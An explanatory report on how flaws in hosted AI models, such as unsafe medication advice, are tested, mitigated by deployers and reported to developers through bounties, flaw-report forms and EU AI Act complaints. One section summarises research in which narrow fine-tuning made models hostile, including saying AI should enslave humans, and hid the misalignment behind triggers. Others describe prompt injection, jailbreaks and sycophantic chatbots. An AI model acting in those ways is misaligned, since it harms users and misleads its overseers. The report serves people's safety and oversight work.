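The developers' strongest argument for limiting access is the risk of misuse. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's underlying abilities could help people carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. A version without safeguards would give careful researchers better evidence, but it would also make those abilities available to attackers. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so developers have good reason to check who is asking.

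Developers also worry about distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's replies and trains another model to imitate them. According to Finout, the safeguards on Fable 5 included a filter for distillation. Large numbers of queries and complete chains of thought help both honest testers and anyone trying to copy a model.

Deeper access also carries a security risk, because each additional person or connection that has it creates another way for weights or confidential information to leak. Limiting how fast a system can return output makes weights harder to steal but also slows legitimate tests.

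These arguments justify careful vetting for access to a model without safeguards, especially one that is good at cyberattacks. They are much weaker grounds for suspending somebody who documents bad advice about missed tablets, since that work needs neither dangerous knowledge nor special access. They also don't justify letting the developer choose its critics. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended an access programme run by an independent intermediary, which could check applicants without asking the company whether it approves of their research.

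### What the EU Code promises evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice tries to accommodate both sides. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, limiting API access to vetted users is listed as a possible safety measure, but developers that sign also make specific promises to outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary and offers companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The promises on monitoring a model after its release are these:

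| Subject | What signatories promise | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Free access | Adequate free access for an adequate number of independent external evaluators | No minimum number; developers publish selection criteria |
| Model versions | The most capable version on the market for the risk in question, and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists | Selection and security rules may differ between versions |
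| Reasoning | Chains of thought for both versions | Only if available |
| Test data | No training on evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission; results used only to assess and reduce systemic risk | None stated for these promises |
| Retaliation | No legal or technical retaliation for testing or publishing findings | Evaluators must meet five conditions |
| Publication | No delay or block beyond 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings | Longer if exceptionally necessary, for example if publication would materially increase the risk |

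To stay protected from retaliation, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, or deliberately and unlawfully obtain or use confidential user data. If they come across such data, they must collect only what they need, keep it private and delete it as soon as the law allows. They must not deliberately use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure, which must respect the 30-day limit.

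Signatories also promise independent external evaluations as part of the full risk assessment before release. They can go ahead without them if they search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but they must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories don't have to provide either these evaluations or free access after release for models they consider at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

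An evaluator who is given access has considerable protection. "Technical retaliation" would naturally include closing an account in response to a test, and the access covers models that ordinary customers can't buy. But the chapter deals only with systemic risks from the most advanced models. Every signatory has to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer may identify others, including risks to public health, but it doesn't have to give access to every group that wants to study them.

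The promises cover independent external evaluators, whom developers select from applicants. They don't clearly cover a reporter with an ordinary paid account, or the clinic when it checks advice about missed tablets. Both must still follow the developer's usual terms of service.

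## What can an API customer decide and change without the developer?

Without the developer's agreement, an API customer can refuse to use a model, restrict what it does, or change the instructions and checks around it. A clinic, for example, can do much of this the same day. But the customer can't change the model that everyone else uses.

### Decisions after a bad test

Before the health charity runs its 500 test conversations, it should decide what failure rate it would accept, such as one harmful conversation in 1,000. Six failures in 500 would then be enough to decide against launching, because even the bottom of the confidence interval, 0.4%, is four times that limit. Refusing to launch needs less evidence than any other decision, and if the harm is severe, one confirmed transcript may be enough. The charity should still consider what its users would do without the assistant. If they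 now wait days for an answer, not launching would leave them with that delay.

If all six failures concerned medicines, the charity could launch the assistant for other topics only. It would need evidence that those topics are safe and that its software can recognise a question about medicines. Its 250 harmless conversations on other topics aren't enough, because showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Some of these should begin with a question about an appointment and move on to medicines.

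To justify switching models, the charity should run the same conversations on both, and 500 on each would probably be too few. A customer can also choose a model for its speed, as Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, did. Its AI Consult tool sends clinicians' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and warns of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda can easily substitute another model. It chose GPT-4o because a fast answer was more useful during a visit than the better performance of reasoning models on hard questions.

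A deployer whose current snapshot works well can stay on it when a newer model fails. It should first run both on the same tests, since the newer model may have fixed other faults. This option lasts only until the developer retires the snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though it may give less if safety requires it.

The charity could also have a nurse approve every reply, but it would then need to test the nurses as well as the model. It could mix 20 known bad replies into their normal work and count how many they catch. Even if they catch all 20, they might still miss up to 14% of bad replies. This would also be expensive, because at ten replies per conversation and 30 seconds per reply, 100,000 conversations a year would take more than 8,000 hours, or about five full-time nurses.

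### Instructions and documents

A deployer that goes ahead can try to correct the model's behaviour from outside, most simply by editing the system prompt. Prompts work well for local rules that a model could not know. Penda's prompt defines when AI Consult should return green (no concern), yellow (a moderate concern) or red (a serious one), with examples of each. Early on, the tool raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

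In the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the prompts, clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated. After that, the weekly rate was between 4% and 7%. Clinicians rated only one response in eight, and they were also getting used to the tool, so the new prompts may not explain the whole drop.

The model may not follow its prompt. The other clinic's prompt already included a rule against recommending a change of dose, but the model still told a patient to take two tablets. A firmer rule might stop that answer but also make the model refuse to explain ordinary dosing instructions, so the clinic has to rerun its whole test after each edit.

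Customers can use documents to fill gaps in a model's knowledge or update it. Their staff can put a summary of a guideline in the prompt, or their software can search a collection for relevant passages and add them to each request. This fails if the search finds the wrong passage, the document is out of date, or the model misreads it.

Penda's prompt includes summaries of clinical guidelines and information about diseases in Kenya. In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Nobody tested a version without the guidelines, so the trial doesn't show how much the guidelines helped.

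### Filters and human review

A deployer can add its own filters to the developer's. These may be lists of banned words, small classifiers or a second language model that checks each reply before the user sees it. The charity could use its automatic grader this way. With 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the grader would stop 1,140 of the 1,200 harmful conversations expected in a year. It would also interrupt nearly 2,000 harmless ones, and every check would delay the reply.

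AI Consult provides data on how well a language model works as a checker, although it checks clinicians' work instead of another model's replies. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the tool's last response on the diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green, meaning the diagnosis had passed the check. The physicians' ratings were also uncertain, because two of them often disagreed about the same visit.

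The software can pass a conversation to a person instead of just blocking the reply. This suits rare, serious cases that the deployer knows how to recognise, such as a caller who mentions suicide. The charity's grader would flag eight or nine conversations a day, which two nurses could probably handle. But a handover fails if the filter misses the case, nobody is free, or the person makes the wrong decision.

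The last of these problems was common in the Kenyan trial. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The reviewing physicians considered nearly all the alerts sound and judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. In the earlier study, an infant with low oxygen levels died after AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another breathing check. Red alerts weren't reliably visible at that stage, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw them.

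### Fine-tuning through the developer's API

Fine-tuning gives a customer more control over the model than any other option they can buy. The clinic would upload a few hundred patient questions, each with a nurse-approved answer, and get back a private variant of the model. That variant might answer questions about missed tablets more consistently than the original model would with any prompt, but another clinic asking the same question would still get the original model's bad answer.

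OpenAI is winding down fine-tuning, and in July 2026 it stopped accepting new training jobs from past customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. Google has also offered fine-tuning for some Gemini models, and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, but a customer should check what either company still sells. A deployer that wants lasting control can fine-tune an open-weight model instead.

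### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Training on one task can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the retrained model did so more than 80% of the time.

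The researchers then asked the new model questions that had nothing to do with code. It gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

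Models trained on secure code didn't behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the training answers, not only on their content.

A clinic might train a model on old chat transcripts without noticing that some contain careless advice. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

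The effect is less common than the first results might suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original team had picked its eight main questions because they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models. Those two were among the largest, so customers of large commercial models have little reason to be reassured.

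Researchers disagree about how easily a customer can prevent this misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early kept at least 90% of the task performance with no significant misalignment. They could not retrieve intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, to 3% of its previous value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

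Betley and colleagues doubt that such simple measures are enough. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also tried different learning schedules for one task, and found no strong run that learned it equally well and stayed better aligned. A lower learning rate is easy to try, but the clinic would still have to test the result on much more than tablets.

Adding good examples may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. They then asked the model the usual test questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

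| Share of insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

The misbehaviour had survived, but it appeared mainly when a question resembled the bad training data. Training on insecure code first and then on as many as 10,000 good examples gave a similar result. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on mixed transcripts therefore needs to retest it with questions that resemble the worst transcripts. It should also be careful about using another model to write its examples. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a misaligned model's number sequences could pass on its misalignment, even after researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

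### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda did not fine-tune GPT-4o. It improved its results by changing the prompt, the software and the way its clinicians worked.

The first version of AI Consult, in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the tool's advice could still have been harmful. Clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically while they typed their notes.

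From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

During a trial period in the first month, Penda found that responses were arriving too late and rewrote the software to return them in under three seconds on average. From March, Penda also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, before the patient left to collect any medicine. Experienced colleagues shared examples of useful alerts, and managers showed each clinician how often they left serious alerts unresolved compared with their peers.

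| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

From March, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. These figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without it and 50% with it. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits at the start, and this later fell to 20%. The rate stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them.

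The change in behaviour is good evidence that the coaching and faster software helped. The size of their effect on errors is less clear, because the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap and clinicians would probably have improved with practice anyway. The extra care also lengthened visits, which had a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a larger test of whether patients did better. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinicians at 16 clinics treated 9,691 patients, and again a random half of the clinicians used AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering a safety problem. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool,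 but the result was consistent with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and treatment plans. The trial is more independent than the first study, which OpenAI funded and helped analyse. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the trial but had no part in its design or analysis.

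### Did Penda's lessons reach OpenAI's models?

There is no public evidence that these findings changed OpenAI's models. In its account of the first study, OpenAI says that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor" and credits Penda's implementation for much of the benefit, but doesn't mention any change to a model. When OpenAI (2026) launched a set of healthcare products in January, it cited the study as evidence that such tools can improve care. But it credited feedback that had informed its training to a network of more than 260 physicians, who had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs.

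OpenAI could have used what it learned at Penda without announcing it. Its staff helped write the study, and it selected the physicians who rated the visits. But a deployer can't count on a developer to use what it learned just because they worked together.

Penda's improvements protect only its own patients. In one visit during the first study, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and AI Consult did not suggest a safer one. Penda could add a warning about that drug to its prompt, but this would not make GPT-4o any less likely to miss the danger at other clinics.

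## By what routes does a report of harm reach the developer?

A tester who wants a model corrected has to get the evidence to its developer. They can press a button in the product, fill in a form, email a safety address or speak to whoever manages their account. They can also submit the finding to a bug bounty, join a group of invited experts, or send the developer a research paper before publishing it. Developers promise a reply through only some of these routes.

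### Buttons, forms and mailboxes

The quickest route is the thumbs-down button below a reply, which Anthropic says starts the reporting process in Claude. According to an earlier Anthropic help page, *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, the report goes to the company's Trust and Safety team. The page did not promise that the team would respond.

A thumbs-down shows the developer's staff that somebody disliked one reply, but not whether the model fails once in ten conversations or once in 10,000. Replies from an API have no thumbs-down button, so the health charity could not have used this route for its 500 test conversations.

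Anthropic also monitors a mailbox for reports of erroneous, biased or offensive responses. On a more recent help page, Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate a safety problem. It has a separate form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. A universal jailbreak is a technique that consistently gets past a model's safeguards on many different harmful questions.

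OpenAI and Google each have several reporting forms, and it can be hard to choose between them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that more than one of OpenAI's options may cover the same problem. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its bounty for AI products accepts only three, and Google sends complaints about content elsewhere. Many AI researchers who spoke to the team didn't know about the reporting routes, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

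The team examined these four company forms between July 2025 and January 2026:

| | Anthropic (HackerOne) | Google (AI bounty) | OpenAI (Report Content) | OpenAI (Bugcrowd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Security vulnerabilities | Security vulnerabilities | Safety incidents | Security vulnerabilities |
| Required fields | 5 | 8–9 | 6–9 | 4 |
| Accepts anonymous reports | Yes | No | No | No |
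| Process for sharing reports with other organisations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Route to public disclosure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the charity's model came from OpenAI, the finding would belong on the Report Content form, which is the only one of the four with no process for sharing a report or making it public.

### Account managers, invited experts and research papers

A business with a large contract can take a problem to its account manager, who has a commercial reason to answer and may know which engineer to ask. But the manager may treat the problem as one customer's support request, and other customers may never benefit. Penda Health had an even closer connection, since OpenAI's staff worked on its first study. A charity that spends $107 on a test is unlikely to have an account manager or the developer's staff working on its study.

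Developers also invite experts to look for particular harms. OpenAI has run private bounty campaigns on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which researchers can apply to join. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak in 2025. Invited experts report to a team that has asked for their findings, so they are more likely to get a response than someone writing to a mailbox. However, the developer chooses the subject, and may not have asked anyone to test the model's advice about missed tablets.

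Academics often warn a developer before they publish. In July 2024, OpenAI's security bounty rules gave an address for research papers and said the company might reward work on model safety in a few cases. A planned publication date gives the developer a reason to act, but it doesn't guarantee a fix. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a team that warned several companies that a single hidden character in a text could disrupt their language models. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

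### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for finding flaws in a company's products. Bounties tend to come with clearer promises to the reporter than a mailbox does. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI promised a prompt first response, a detailed explanation if it lowered a report's priority, and credit for the first person to report a flaw that led to a change. In return, reporters had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

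Most bounties are for security flaws, though. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies that make AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
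| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (invented information) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues examined 320 public incidents involving AI companies and found that most concerned content safety, while company policies focused on technical vulnerabilities.

Companies gave different reasons for the exclusions. Meta cited problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and Amazon said that hallucinations have no clear effect on security. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That is a fair reason not to pay someone who gets a chatbot to swear, but not to ignore bad medical advice, which harms the patient who receives it even if it appears only in their session.

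### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety and abuse risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents, such as those in the company's browser. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. A report of prompt injection qualifies if the attack makes a user's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful at least 50% of the time.

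The bounty also covers agents that take disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and other harmful agent actions if the report shows plausible and material harm. Researchers can also report ways to evade account restrictions or bans, and replies that reveal OpenAI's confidential information, including information about its models' reasoning.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this public programme. It also excludes general breaches of its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as rude replies or information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

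OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams triage the submissions and can move a report from one programme to the other. The bounty runs on Bugcrowd, a platform that manages such programmes for companies. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a serious, consistently reproducible problem if they also recommend clear steps to address it. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much.

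A few days after the launch, Bugcrowd listed two rewarded reports, with an average payment of $500, according to Quinn. The security bounty's average over the previous three months was similar, at about $591. But in November, OpenAI raised the maximum for an exceptional security finding to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), about 23 times the maximum announced for safety.

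### Why a 1% failure fits a bounty badly

The charity's finding fits none of the categories OpenAI lists. Bad medical advice can lead directly to harm, so OpenAI might consider the report case by case, but the charity would struggle to propose a discrete fix.

The problem would also be hard to demonstrate, because no single prompt reliably triggers it. Bounty staff normally check a report by following its steps. If a conversation goes wrong 1.2% of the time, an engineer who runs it ten times has only an 11% chance of seeing the failure, and needs about 250 runs for a 95% chance.

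Some of the six failing conversations may go wrong more often than that, so the charity should replay each one 100 times before reporting it. If one fails in 60 of the 100 runs, the charity has a reproducible bug to submit. If each of the six fails only once or twice, the developer will need the whole test set to see the problem.

A developer that reproduces the failure still has no faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its security bounty in 2024 because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and said that they often need substantial research. This is a good reason to send such reports to a research team instead of a security team, but not to pay less for them, since gathering careful evidence of a widespread problem may take more work than finding a single bug.

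The developer may also deny that a 1.2% rate is a flaw. Everyone agrees that one customer should never see another's files, but no model gives perfect medical advice. The charity will accept one harmful conversation in 1,000, but the developer might reply that its model does better than the alternatives available to most users, or that the test contained unusually hard questions. Without an agreed limit, bounty staff have no rule for deciding whether to pay. They would also struggle to identify duplicates, since two testers who ask different questions about insulin may or may not have found the same flaw.

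These problems can be solved. At Generative Red Team 2, an event at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, participants received documents describing what a model was meant to do. They submitted statistically valid reports of its failures, and an independent panel settled disputes. A permanent bounty could work similarly if the developer published the failure rates it would accept.

Checking statistical reports would take more staff time than replaying a single attack, and bounty teams already handle many automated submissions. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how the software hosting site GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes.

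### Proposals for a common system

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposes a reporting system for all kinds of AI flaws. Longpre and Appel, two of the 34, summarise it in a shorter article, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Every tester would use a standard flaw report, which identifies the system, describes the problem, explains how to reproduce it and lists any policies it breaks. For a problem with a model's outputs, testers would also report how often it happens.

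Each developer would publish rules of engagement that say what testers may do, and offer a safe harbour to those who follow them. It would widen its bounty to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. It would also replace the usual email address with a system that lets testers report anonymously and stay in contact while staff reproduce and fix the flaw.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on models from five companies currently has to contact each company separately. Telling only one leaves the others' users exposed, while publishing the details immediately may help attackers. The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send the report to every affected company and set a period for repairs before the public sees it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations could subscribe to labels on these reports, so that Meta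 would receive every report about Llama 3.3 and a government agency every report about cybersecurity.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that such a centre would attract attackers because it would hold reports of unfixed flaws. Their system, FLARE-AI, reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally.

FLARE-AI is also the main attempt so far to put the standard report into practice. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters first say whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. They then see only the questions relevant to their case, six of which are compulsory. They can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. Several organisations that helped develop the system have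 committed to connecting to it. Security researchers have tried early versions, but the team has yet to measure whether the system increases reporting or speeds up triage.

Progress on the other proposals is uneven. OpenAI's new bounty covers more than security but doesn't list harmful advice among its main subjects. HackerOne's safe harbour applies only to companies that adopt it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supported safe harbours and a system for reporting harmful events, but it has no legal force.

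No single centre coordinates reports of AI flaws, but CERT, CISA and MITRE, three American organisations that help coordinate responses to software vulnerabilities, have begun to handle some that involve AI. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with their competitors.

### A flaw report for the charity

The charity might report its finding as follows. The model's name and some details are invented.

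| Field | The charity's entry | What it lets the developer do |
|---|---|---|
| Version and access | `model-x-2026-09-14`, through the developer's own API, from the UK, November 2–6, 2026 | Test the same version and rule out a fault in the chat app or another company's servers |
| Settings | Temperature 1; web search off; replies limited to 400 tokens; full system prompt attached | Recreate the test and check whether the system prompt contributes to the failure |
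| Problem | The model names a dose or tells someone with urgent symptoms to wait, against its instructions | Send the report to the right team and look for similar cases |
| Prompts | All 500 conversations attached, with invented users. On replay, one of the six failing conversations failed in 60 of 100 runs, and the others in one to four | Begin with the most reproducible case and look for a pattern in the rest |
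| Rate | 6 of 500 conversations, or 1.2% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 2.6%); two nurses confirmed each failure | Decide how large its own test must be to find the problem |
| Severity | High: a wrong dose or a delay could put someone in hospital, and the user may not notice the error | Rank this report against others |
| Affected users | Members of the public with health questions; about 1,200 harmful conversations expected per 100,000 | Estimate the harm among customers with similar services |
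| Other models | A second company's model failed in 2 of 500 conversations | Consider whether the flaw is common to many models |
| Publication | Planned in 90 days; no one else has the report | Plan a response before the findings become public |
| Test of success | No confirmed harmful replies in 3,000 new conversations, and no more refusals than before on 200 ordinary questions | Agree in advance what would count as a fix |

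Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the reporter's location and how the reporter accessed the model. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a general text box. Organisations that receive reports also said that the reporter's publication plans are critical for deciding what to handle first, but only Google's and CERT's forms, among those surveyed, ask about them.

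The charity proposes its test of success as a way to settle the dispute over thresholds. Three thousand clean conversations would be enough to show that the model meets the charity's limit. The test also counts refusals, because a repair could make the model useless by stopping it from discussing medicines at all.

This test is demanding. Even a repaired model with only one harmful conversation in 10,000 would fail it about a quarter of the time. The developer might reasonably ask for a larger sample with one failure allowed. The two sides should agree on the rule before the repair, when neither knows which rule will favour it.

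### Reports that never arrive

The charity could attach all its conversations because it had invented the users. Deployers often have stronger evidence in their logs, but those logs contain real patients' medicines, illnesses and family problems. Removing the names may not hide the patients' identities. A clinic can rewrite the conversation with a fictional patient and see whether the model still fails, but changing the personal details may make the failure disappear.

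Privacy concerns can also stop ordinary staff from reporting problems. Anthropic lets a business customer switch off thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback for its whole organisation. This may keep confidential conversations inside the business, but it also removes employees' easiest way to report a bad reply.

Sometimes the evidence is illegal. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, a tester may commit a crime by keeping the image or sending it to the developer. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database offered guidance on this in its reporting form. FLARE-AI stops such reports and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

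Language is another obstacle. Anthropic has offered its help centre in 12 language versions, but this doesn't show which languages the staff who read reports understand. Translation software can help them read a report, but it may hide the flaw being reported. If a model uses a Swahili phrase that local patients take to mean twice the intended dose, a correct-looking English translation could make the reply seem harmless. The experts consulted on FLARE-AI also came mainly from North American and European organisations, so its designers may have missed problems that people elsewhere face when reporting harm.

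Some harms take months to appear. A lonely user might gradually stop seeing friends while a chatbot agrees with every complaint about them. No single reply would seem serious enough to report, and the feedback button under each reply covers only that reply. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that sycophancy can look minor in one person's conversations but become severe across a society. FLARE-AI now has separate questions about harm to individuals and to society, but someone still has to connect the conversations, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

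Deployers may also fix the problem themselves and tell nobody. After the double-dose reply, the clinic can edit its system prompt in an afternoon. Reporting the failure would take more staff time, might expose the clinic to complaints, and would bring it little benefit once its own patients were safe.

Unreported failures add up when many deployers use the same model. Suppose 100 clinics each have 500 conversations a month and the model gives dangerous advice once in 5,000. Each clinic would see a failure about once every ten months and could easily dismiss it as a fluke. Together the clinics would see about ten a month, but no one would know that unless the clinics reported their failures to the same place.

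## When do regulators, courts and publicity force a change?

If a developer ignores a flaw report or fixes only part of the problem, the tester can turn to a regulator, a court or the press. In Europe, an organisation that builds on a hosted model now has a formal right to complain about the model's developer. In the United States, most of the pressure on developers has come from lawsuits.

### The complaint route under the EU's AI Act

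Suppose the clinic with the missed-tablet problem is in the EU and offers its assistant under its own name. The AI Act calls it a downstream provider, and it can complain if it thinks the developer has broken Articles 53 to 55, the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act as amended in July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI rules, a complaint could lead to these steps:

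1. The clinic sends a signed form to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the clinic must explain why it qualifies and give enough information for officials to assess the alleged breach. It must also identify the rules it believes the developer broke, under the original text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*.
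2. Officials normally talk to the developer first. If that isn't enough, they can formally demand documents and other information under the European Commission's *Article 91*. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.
3. If the information is insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, they can test the model themselves. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets them request access through an API or by other means, including source code.
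4. The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request risk-reduction measures only if its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. If the developer offers its own remedy during talks, the Commission can make that offer binding.
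5. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The European Commission's testers can get far more access than a paying customer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them request the model's weights, the servers that run it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't see which tests they run. In urgent cases, where there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

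The Commission, not the clinic, decides whether to open proceedings. If it opens them because of the clinic's complaint and later wants to close them without a penalty, it must first let the clinic give its views.

### Why a harmful reply is not a breach by itself

Articles 53 to 55 mostly cover what a developer must document, disclose, assess and report. They don't set a maximum rate of bad answers. Even if the clinic proves that 20 of its 200 test replies recommended a double dose, it would still have to connect that advice to something the developer failed to do.

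| Duty | Developers it covers | What the clinic would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Tell downstream providers about the model's abilities and limits (Article 53) | Most developers of general-purpose models | The developer left out information about unsafe medical advice that the clinic needed |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Those with the most advanced models | The bad advice is part of a risk on a European scale, and the developer didn't properly assess or reduce it |
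| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Those with the most advanced models | The advice led to serious harm, and the developer knew but didn't report it |

Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, which has little to do with bad advice.

The clinic's own tests can't prove any of the three breaches in the table. Knowing what the developer's internal tests had found would help prove the first. The second would require evidence from many other organisations, since a risk to one clinic's patients is not systemic. The third looks easier to prove, but the clinic may not know whether the developer sent the AI Office a report.

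A dated flaw report would help with the first and third, because the developer could not then claim it hadn't been told. The clinic can complain before it can prove the whole case, as long as the complaint is reasoned and includes enough evidence for officials to assess. Officials can ask for the internal records.

### Who can use the EU's reporting channels?

The AI Office has three reporting channels, and they cover different people and different complaints:

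| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream providers' complaints | Organisations whose AI systems use another company's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, but not breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
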